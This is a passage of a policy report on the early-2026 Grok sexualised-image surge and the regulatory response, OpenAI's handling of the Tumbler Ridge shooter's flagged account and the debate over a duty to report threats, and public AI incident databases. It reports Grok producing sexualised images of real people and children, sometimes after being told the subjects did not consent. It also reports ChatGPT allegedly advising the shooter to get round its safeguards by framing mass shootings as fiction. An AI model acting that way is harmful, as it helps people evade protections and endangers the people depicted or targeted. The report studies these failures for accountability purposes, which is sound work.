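| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images of women, men or children, or 65% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of what the account posted | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

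The counts are closer than they seem. Oh's rate works out to about 160,000 images a day, and the Times' total to 200,000 a day. CCDH's count is higher partly because it included images of men and children. CCDH also counted underwear and swimwear as sexual, so many of its three million images show people in bikinis rather than nude.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing in a similar number of images, less than a third of CCDH's rate. Most of the period he studied was before the surge, and he checked by hand only the pictures in which the Google model estimated that someone was 18 or younger, so he would have missed any child the model classified as an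 adult. The number of sexualised images of children is therefore uncertain, but even Bouchaud's rate would mean about 6,900 across all 4.6 million images.

None of the four counts measured consent, and some users may have wanted pictures of themselves in swimwear. Bouchaud's data on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok suggest that these users were a minority. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image, but only about 7 percent were new posts or replies to the user's own posts. Even if all of that 7 percent asked for an image, at least seven in ten image requests would still have come from people replying to somebody else.

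### What moved the company

The earliest admission came from Grok's own account, which posted by 3 January about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent fixes. Since a chatbot writes that account's posts, this is poor evidence of what xAI's staff were doing. TechSpot reported that a spokesperson for X put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. But X could not keep up by suspending users one at a time while Grok was posting thousands of new pictures an hour.

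| January 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | French ministers report the images to prosecutors |
| 5 | Britain's communications regulator contacts X; the Consumer Federation of America sends its second letter |
| 8–9 | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | The British regulator opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation; X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
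| 15 | A campaign by advocacy groups asks Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps |
| Later that week | California sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter; the Philippines blocks Grok |
| 23 | 35 state attorneys general write to xAI |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

X made its first change after a week of press coverage and threats from governments, before any country had blocked Grok. It made the broader change on 14 January, after two countries had blocked Grok and on the day California announced its investigation. The blocks and investigations are the most likely cause of the broader change, though bad publicity was also growing. The campaign's letters to Apple and Google, California's cease-and-desist letter and the 35 attorneys general came too late to have caused either change.

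Governments that blocked Grok also obtained promises. The Philippines restored access on 21 January after xAI committed to removing certain tools, and Malaysia did so two days later, citing X's new safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February. Japan took a milder approach and got less. Its Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and handed over written questions, but was still waiting for an answer a week later.

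Civil society influenced these events through the authorities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*, California's letter cited an analysis of roughly 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. Those details match Bouchaud's study, which AI Forensics had published less than two weeks earlier. The state gave xAI five days to say what it was doing about the problem.

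The 35 attorneys general acknowledged that xAI had taken some steps. According to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*, they still wanted to know how xAI would stop Grok from producing sexualised images, remove existing ones, suspend the users responsible and check that its safeguards worked across the whole platform. They also asked for a simple control that would let X users stop Grok from editing their pictures.

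### Whether the restrictions worked

Paying users made 22 percent of the images before the change of 8–9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". The number of images fell sharply, as Conger and colleagues found, but the change did not help women whose pictures subscribers had altered.

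X's 14 January restriction applied to paying users too. X also said it would block all users from generating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where this is illegal, but did not make clear where that was. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images from Grok's account showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. A paywall does not restrict what paying users can request, so X had probably begun to filter requests by then. The filter was narrow, because a week later the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

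The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could make far more explicit pictures in private. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images from Grok Imagine that appeared to show minors. It reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, the French trusted flagger. In February Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described a test in which nine of the agency's reporters found that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people after being told that the subjects did not consent. The reporters told Grok in some prompts that the people pictured were abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

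X was also slow to take down what Grok had posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct URL could still view the image.

In March xAI restricted Grok Imagine to paying subscribers. But in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-made images still on the platform.

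### Where the cases stand

Most of the authorities that opened cases in January and February had not announced a decision by late 2026.

| Authority | Latest known position |
| --- | --- |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Found in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Investigation open, no finding yet |
| European Commission | Investigation open, no decision by 3 December |
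| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices in February; Musk did not attend a hearing in April; investigation continuing at that time |
| British and Irish data protection regulators | Opened investigations in February |
| California's attorney general | Sent a cease-and-desist letter in January; no public response from xAI at the time |
| 35 state attorneys general | Asked xAI for specific information in January; its answer is not known |

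Victims have also gone to court. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over sexual images that a Grok user had made from their pictures, and Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in June. The city of Baltimore has brought a consumer protection case.

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In October it narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that unverified accounts could, under some conditions, see pornography that X was supposed to keep from children. X fixed this flaw immediately, and it had no direct connection with the Grok reports that started the case. In February, Ofcom had decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The case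 is therefore about what X did, although the most explicit images came from xAI's separate app and website.

In Brussels the dispute is partly about whether X should have foreseen the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three yearly risk reports under the Act lists Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or one of its "related systems". The EU's power over ChatGPT's chat function may depend on the same term. If the Commission disagrees with her, a platform could add a chatbot and leave it out of its risk assessment.

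The Commission has fined X €120 million under the same law, but for other breaches, including the design of X's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to have the fine annulled. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people began to apply in the week of Vergnolle's article. She doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the old ones.

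### How close the August warning came

The groups were right about the most important point. They identified the key safeguard, noted how easily the company could do without it and predicted a very large number of images if it did. A conditional forecast like this is easier to get right, but the groups had tested the product and given a reason for expecting the company to go without the safeguard.

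The groups were less accurate about how the harm would happen. Their letter was about nude videos from the Grok Imagine app, but the flood was mostly still pictures of people in bikinis and underwear, which Grok's account posted under the victims' own posts. The letter did not mention that account's behaviour, although users had been exploiting it since May. Much of what the groups wrote about children concerned those who might use the app, but in January children also appeared in the pictures. An official who acted on the letter by securing the spicy option would have left Grok's account on X unchanged.

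xAI could have prevented most of the public images in August by applying its limit on real photographs to every version of Grok, including that account. The fall to below 10 percent in January shows that this was technically possible, and quickly. A weaker measure would have been to let Grok alter a picture only at the request of the person who posted it. Users could have got round that by saving the photograph and posting it themselves, but they could no longer have undressed a stranger with one reply.

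Even without either rule, a small check of Grok's output would have revealed the problem. About half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, so a random sample of 20 would have been enough to see the pattern. At the rate CCDH found, a reviewer would have needed to check about 600 images for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one sexualised image of a child. During the surge, Grok's account posted that many images in about two minutes. But checking requires staff, and Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

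Sending the letter to xAI probably would not have been enough. The company had built the limit itself, so it knew that uploaded photographs were dangerous, and the surge began in earnest when its chief executive shared the results as a joke. The problem seems to have been the company's priorities more than a missing warning. Still, sending xAI a copy would have been easy for the groups and would have made it harder for the company to say later that nobody had told it.

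The authorities that did receive the letter could hardly have finished an investigation in time, given that Ofcom and the Commission were still working on theirs more than ten months after opening them. But in August an attorney general could have asked xAI whether it would keep the limit on real photographs and apply it everywhere Grok could edit a picture, with a five-day deadline like the one California set in January. If xAI had said yes and then let its account undress people, the state would have had a written assurance to use in a case about deceptive business practices. If xAI had refused or said nothing, the attorneys general would have known four months before the surge that they could not rely on the limit.

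## Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's decision not to call the police

The warning about Jesse Van Rootselaar came from OpenAI's own systems, not from a helpline or a relative. In June 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed her ChatGPT account and closed it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Companies rarely explain how they decide whether to pass a warning to someone who can act on it, but the shooting forced OpenAI to explain part of its decision.

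### From the flag to the shooting

Much of what OpenAI has confirmed is in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation, and the account was banned. But OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

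O'Leary did not describe the conversations or mention any disagreement among staff, but press reports have supplied some of these details. Van Dort, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees read the posts. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that some of these employees thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police.

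The people suing OpenAI claim that two reviewers believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's government alleges that the review team wanted to refer the case to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that company leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these claims.

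If the reviewers agreed that the case fell below the threshold, the threshold may have been too high. If managers overruled them, the people who read the messages were right about the danger, and OpenAI needed a rule on who could reject their advice and on what grounds. It had already released the April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police. Giansante writes that Van Rootselaar used "various accounts" after the ban, but OpenAI's letter mentions only one.

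On 10 February, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account.

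British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the killings, but the law professor Robert Diab points out that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well (*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*). Officers had gone to her home several times on mental-health calls, and hospitals had admitted her against her will more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and the guns' lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, had petitioned to get them back.

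Diab takes this as a sign that OpenAI knew much less than the professionals nearby. But it also means that the police could have judged the risk from a report better than OpenAI could. A conversation about gun violence is more worrying when the user has recently been in hospital and there have been guns in the house. The RCMP might not have acted on a report in June, eight months before the attack, but OpenAI did not give it one to consider.

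### The old criteria and the new ones

Before the letter, OpenAI had said publicly that it could report a user to the police if a reviewer determined that the user was an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. O'Leary wrote in her letter that mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts had since helped refine the criteria.

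| | June 2025 | Revised criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What OpenAI looks for | "Credible and imminent planning" | An "imminent and credible risk" |
| Target, means and timing of an attack | Not stated in the letter | The user need not discuss them |
| Difficult cases | Human reviewers | Mental health and behavioural experts help |
| Van Rootselaar's first account | Ban, no referral | OpenAI says it would refer the account |

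The change from planning to risk is important because someone can be dangerous without telling a chatbot where and when they will attack, and a rule that requires evidence of a plan will miss them. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account also implies that the company had enough information in June 2025 to justify calling the police, but that its rule prevented it. That statement is easy to make in hindsight, though, and OpenAI has not said how many other banned accounts it would refer on the same grounds.

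O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the shooting. OpenAI had therefore probably begun to loosen its criteria while Van Rootselaar was still alive. If it had checked its old bans against the revised rule, it might have found her account, but this is uncertain because O'Leary also credited "continued learnings", some of which could date from after the attack. In early March, according to Diab, Solomon obtained Altman's assurance that OpenAI would review past cases under the new protocols.

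OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police so that referrals about possible violence arrive quickly. It committed to getting better at detecting banned users who return, periodically reassessing its automated systems' thresholds, and directing users in distress to local helplines.

By April, the company had published a fuller description of the process. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, including any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it. If a case shows signs of potentially serious harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria. They notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI tells only the user about most bans for violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The June 2025 ban was one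 of these, so only the user learned of it.

This process depends on people having time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to read through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman named Sarah felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's own description of the process includes no staff numbers or waiting times.

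If about a dozen employees did read the posts, overwork is a poor explanation for the decision in June 2025. Overwork could lead to similar decisions under the new criteria, because judging whether someone without a stated plan is dangerous takes a reviewer longer than checking whether a user has named a target.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots but gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests, so there is no way to tell how much difference the new criteria made. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these figures.

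One of the two cases it cited as examples is still in dispute. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had suggested or encouraged the plans.

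### The case for a legal duty to report threats

OpenAI's decisions are a strong argument for a common legal rule. The company judged that the same conversations fell below its threshold for calling the police in June 2025 and above it in February 2026, although no law had changed in between. Other developers could set different thresholds, and a user banned from one chatbot can move to another. A legal duty would at least require every developer to apply the same test.

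It would also take the decision away from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", particularly when they face no apparent consequences for missing them (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). Giansante points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. She expects AI companies to tend not to report if the choice is left to them. A company that reports its users to the police may lose customers, and before Tumbler Ridge it faced little risk from staying silent.

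Van Dort proposes a system modeled on American child protection law. Under that law, companies that learn of child sexual exploitation on their services must report it to a national tipline, which forwards reports to the police, or face fines of up to $850,000. Under her proposal, companies would report serious threats to a similar tipline, where independent experts would decide whether the police needed to know. Reviewers at OpenAI would no longer have to make the final decision, and managers could not overrule them.

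She also cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to tell the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life. That duty, in Article 18, applies to hosting services. Like the rules on notices, it covers private ChatGPT conversations only if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, which is unsettled.

American law permits a company to call the police in an emergency but does not require it to. The Stored Communications Act generally bars communication services from giving the government their customers' messages, unless the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. Canadian privacy law has a similar exception. Neither country's law would have prevented OpenAI from calling the RCMP if it had believed there was an emergency. A company acting on vaguer signs of risk may be less sure that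 the American exception protects it, which is a further reason for lawmakers to set the test for when to call the police.

### The case against it

Diab accepts the duties on banks and doctors but thinks AI companies are in a different position. People use chatbots to work on crime novels, act out video game scenes and vent about their frustrations. Clinicians consider a person's history, intentions and access to weapons, and still find threats difficult to assess. OpenAI has only what Diab calls "fragments of language". A company facing fines for failing to report would report anything ambiguous, and the police would have to sort through the reports.

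Planning for a real attack can also look like fiction. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, a reviewer who reasonably dismissed everything that looked like a story could have missed her.

An invented example shows how a more flexible referral rule can add false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users in one country, and ten of them will discuss an attack with it and then carry one out within a year. Under a strict rule, staff refer only people who mention a target, a weapon and a time. They catch two of the ten, along with one in a million harmless users, or about 20 people. Under a flexible rule, staff refer anyone who seems likely to be dangerous. They catch eight of the ten, but also one in 10,000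 harmless users, or about 2,000 people.

The police cannot visit everyone referred under the flexible rule, so suppose they first check the names against their own records and visit only people with a history of violence, seized weapons or mental-health calls. Suppose also that half of the eight future attackers and 1 percent of the harmless people have such a history.

| Invented figures | Strict rule | Flexible rule | Flexible rule plus police records |
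| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future attackers the police visit | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Harmless people the police visit | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Share of visits that are to a future attacker | 9% | 0.4% | 17% |

Under the flexible rule alone, officers would make about 250 visits for every future attacker they reached. With the records, they would reach twice as many attackers as under the strict rule without disturbing more harmless people. A company's lack of context is therefore a good reason not to decide alone, but a weaker reason to keep quiet when someone else can supply that context.

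However, the company would still have sent the police private conversations from 2,000 harmless people. The check would also most affect users with a history of mental illness, who may have been using the chatbot to get help. The police would have had four more future attackers on their list without visiting them, which would look terrible afterwards.

Diab objects to the kind of triage body Van Dort wants because it would still receive fragments of conversations, detached from the person's life. The example suggests that his objection holds if the body sees only the chats. The objection would be much weaker if trained staff could check police and health records, but legislators would then have to let them link people's private conversations to their medical histories.

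OpenAI's referrals have so far been few for a company of its size. If it still had the 800 million weekly users it reported in October 2025, 200 referrals a quarter would be about one user in a million each year. But these referrals are voluntary. Under the child protection law, which carries fines, OpenAI says it sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. Software can recognise known abuse images automatically, so threats would probably produce far fewer reports, but a company can clearly send many more when the law requires it.

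The child protection law also doesn't require companies to look for abuse material. If lawmakers applied the same rule to threats, a company could reduce its duties by monitoring less. A law that required monitoring would force companies to scan millions of private conversations for signs of future crime. OpenAI already does this by choice, but a user who dislikes it can currently switch to a service that doesn't.

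Diab also fears that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think a conversation could lead to a police visit. OpenAI's referral rule covers only harm to others, not suicidal thoughts, but users may not know this. Van Dort, who favours a duty, acknowledges that police visits can startle people and lead to serious harm.

ChatGPT users may already have less privacy than some of them think. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. Although that project is separate from the safety reviews, it weakens any claim that a duty to report would end a private conversation. A duty to report would still intrude further, because it could bring police to a user's home, which reading prompts for training does not.

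The evidence supports a narrow duty to report clear threats to an independent body with trained staff more than a broad duty to report any worrying conversation to the police. Even a narrow duty might have missed Van Rootselaar, whose conversations OpenAI did not consider a clear threat. But the company would have found it harder to ignore its own staff if the law had given them somewhere to send the case.

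### The lawsuits and Canadian law

British Columbia sued OpenAI for negligence in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. According to Weichel, OpenAI had refused the province's request for the chat records. Victims' families, survivors and the local school district are also suing in San Francisco. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, along with the police, health services and schools involved. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California.

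On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. McIntyre reports two main arguments. The first is that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with AI chatbots as it covers books and video games. The second is that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police.

The free speech argument applies better to the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than to the claim about OpenAI not calling the police. A court could decide that the chatbot's answers are protected speech and still ask whether a company that had read them should have called the RCMP, so the argument about duty matters more for that claim.

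Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a company that reviews conversations for danger takes on some responsibility for what it finds.

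On 3 December, in a separate dispute about secrecy, Judge Corley ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act kept the logs private, but she found it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the Act would also be a weaker reason for OpenAI not to contact the police.

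The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were. They won't show who at OpenAI recommended what, or who made the final decision. Internal documents might, but OpenAI is resisting at least one demand for records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce documents related to the shooting, and in October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

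The Canadian federal government's response began in February, when Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and ministers warned that they would quickly change the law if the company did not improve its rules for alerting the police. O'Leary's letter came two days after that meeting. Solomon and the culture minister, Marc Miller, were then drafting laws on privacy and online harms but had not decided whether to include chatbots. Taylor Owen, a member of the government's expert panel on online safety, told Osman that regulation should ensure companies comply, and that using it as a threat to make them regulate themselves was the wrong approach.

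In late May, Giansante wrote that Canada still had no clear legal framework for what an AI company must do when it detects a dangerous user. Diab prefers no such framework and wants governments to negotiate voluntary agreements with other developers, similar to the one with OpenAI. The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George asked instead for a ban on AI tools for children under 16. Such a ban would not have applied to an 18-year-old and would not set rules for when a company should call the police.

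### Who in Tumbler Ridge could have reached OpenAI

Anyone in the town could have filled in OpenAI's web form, but the form is meant for reporting content. A teacher worried about Van Rootselaar would have had no content to report without seeing her conversations. None of the accounts of the case mentions a teacher, relative or neighbour who knew about the conversations or tried to contact the company.

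The police could ask OpenAI for a user's data in an emergency, but an officer would first have needed a reason to think that the person's ChatGPT account mattered. Such requests are rare. Authorities worldwide made ten between July and December 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Authorities made 28 emergency requests in the next six months.

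Her family could not have received an alert in June 2025 because OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that autumn. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot see the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its reviewers find signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it closes a linked account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

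If that alert had existed in June 2025, Van Rootselaar's mother might have learned of the ban, but only if she had already linked the accounts and OpenAI had treated the user as a teenager. Judge Corley noted that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor. In April, OpenAI was also planning to let adult users choose a trusted contact who can receive a notification, but someone planning an attack can choose not to name one.

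The new police contact in Canada is for referrals from OpenAI, and the company has not offered to use it to take questions from a school, clinic or local police officer already worried about someone. Officers deciding whether to return seized guns, for example, might want to know if OpenAI had recently banned a member of the household for violence. Such questions would require legal limits, since the police could otherwise check on anyone they disliked.

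## Incident databases and flaw reports

A helpline that gets no answer from a developer can try to put the case on public record. Three public databases collect cases in which AI has harmed someone: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AIAAIC Repository. AIID was meant to prevent harm as well as record it. According to Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Sean McGregor started it in the hope that AI developers would learn from one another's failures, as the aviation industry does.

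### How a case gets into AIID

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. The report must be a public document about the case, usually a news article, so the nurse in Durban could not just write down what her callers told her. The submitter enters the document's web address, author, date and full text. An editor then adds the report to an existing incident or creates a new one, with a neutral description of about 500 characters and the names of the developer and deployer, if known.

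The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors deciding whether something is an incident: whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate.

The Durban case would probably pass the first four. If neither caller came to lasting harm, it could still count as near harm because a nurse stepped in. It would not normally count if the app's own safeguard had caught the answer. Evidence is the difficulty, because the screenshots and the nurse's message to the company are private. Editors prefer court filings, regulators' notices and independent reporting, but accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. The helpline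 could therefore publish an anonymised account and submit the link.

If the nurse had instead found the bad answer while testing the app, editors would normally file it as an *issue*, AIID's term for a harm that has yet to occur or come to light. They also file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events. Under that rule, the 655 evaluations of chatbot answers to refugees would probably be an issue, as would the Digital Rights Foundation's count of 32 AI cases in Pakistan. Separating issues from incidents is reasonable for a record of events, but a developer would benefit most from hearing about a fault before anyone relies on it.

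### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

People outside the OECD cannot yet submit cases to its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, although the organisation is developing a way for them to do so. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and the majority classification becomes the event's label. Another model writes the summary and fills in details such as the country and the people affected.

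The process covers only the first four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, which is a problem for harms that journalists uncover slowly. The process also depends entirely on news coverage. One entry from September 2026 covers a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI. A minister's warning can be included on the day he gives it, whereas the Durban callers would first need a journalist to cover them.

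AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It is now open to the public, who can submit cases for editors to review. Its scope is wider than AIID's. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that it also covers lost jobs, environmental damage and misleading marketing.

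| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can submit | Anyone with a public source | Nobody outside yet | The public |
| Who decides | Editors | Language models | Editors |
| Latest known size | Incidents numbered up to 1,618 at the end of July 2026 | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |
| Main sources | News and trade media, almost all in English | News outlets | News and trade media |

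These totals are not comparable. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three databases, removed hazards and events without harm, and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD. AIID added 148 incidents in the three months to July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

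### Which harms get recorded

The United States accounted for 46.9 percent of the AIAAIC incidents that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined, followed by Britain with 6.5 percent and China with 5.9 percent. Some of this gap may be real, since Americans were early and heavy users of AI, but press coverage must explain much of it. India, which has far more people than the United States and Britain together, isn't among the leading countries.

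A few people also strongly influence what AIID contains. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. One described searching for more articles about an incident until they added nothing new or time ran out. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented. They advise editors to search local outlets and use non-English search terms "when feasible".

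The number of entries in an incident database is a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number depends on how readily people report harm, how many people use AI, and how often use leads to harm. If recorded harms from health chatbots doubled in a year while the number of users tripled, and reporting habits did not change, the harm per user would have fallen by a third.

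They tried to separate these factors for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm in an American user, or failed to discourage it. AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 incidents were individual cases and three were safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, which summarised wider problems. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about the number of its users affected. The company's own data could therefore change the estimate far more than years of searching the news for individual cases.

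Nobody has published how many pregnant women consult chatbots in Zulu or how many of them have been harmed. When such figures are missing, Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking experts for a plausible range, and giving no estimate if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom. This is better than treating an empty database as evidence of safety. Helplines could narrow the range by asking every caller whether a chatbot had advised them and publishing the monthly count.

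### Whether developers hear about an entry

AIID's guide for editors covers the process from submission to the final publishing checklist but has no step for notifying the developer. The AIID team has tried to get developers and deployers to submit their own accounts of incidents, and since 2023 editors have tagged official responses. Richards and colleagues found that 48 of the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 had at least one tagged response.

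Even that figure is too high. The 48 incidents had 163 tagged documents, and 97 percent did not fit AIID's definition of a response, which was a public official statement from whoever had allegedly developed or deployed the system. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. In others, a company spokesperson answered a journalist, often by blaming the user or another firm. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, and none described what the company had learned or would do differently.

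Later counts of responses may be higher even if companies behave no differently, because the October 2026 guide defines a response as any concrete action that someone takes because of an incident, including a fine, a lawsuit or a police investigation. That definition is more useful for finding out what happened after an incident, but measuring how often developers reply will require separating their actions from everyone else's.

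No study appears to have traced a product change to an entry in any of the three databases. Such a link would be hard to prove because entries usually follow press coverage, from which a company can learn of the problem without the database. Detroit's police, for example, changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. AIID recorded the change, but there is no sign that the entry caused it.

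Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator and checked what the companies told investors before and after. Companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves, and about 1 percent led a company to revise its description of a risk to include details of the incident. In half of the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular report.

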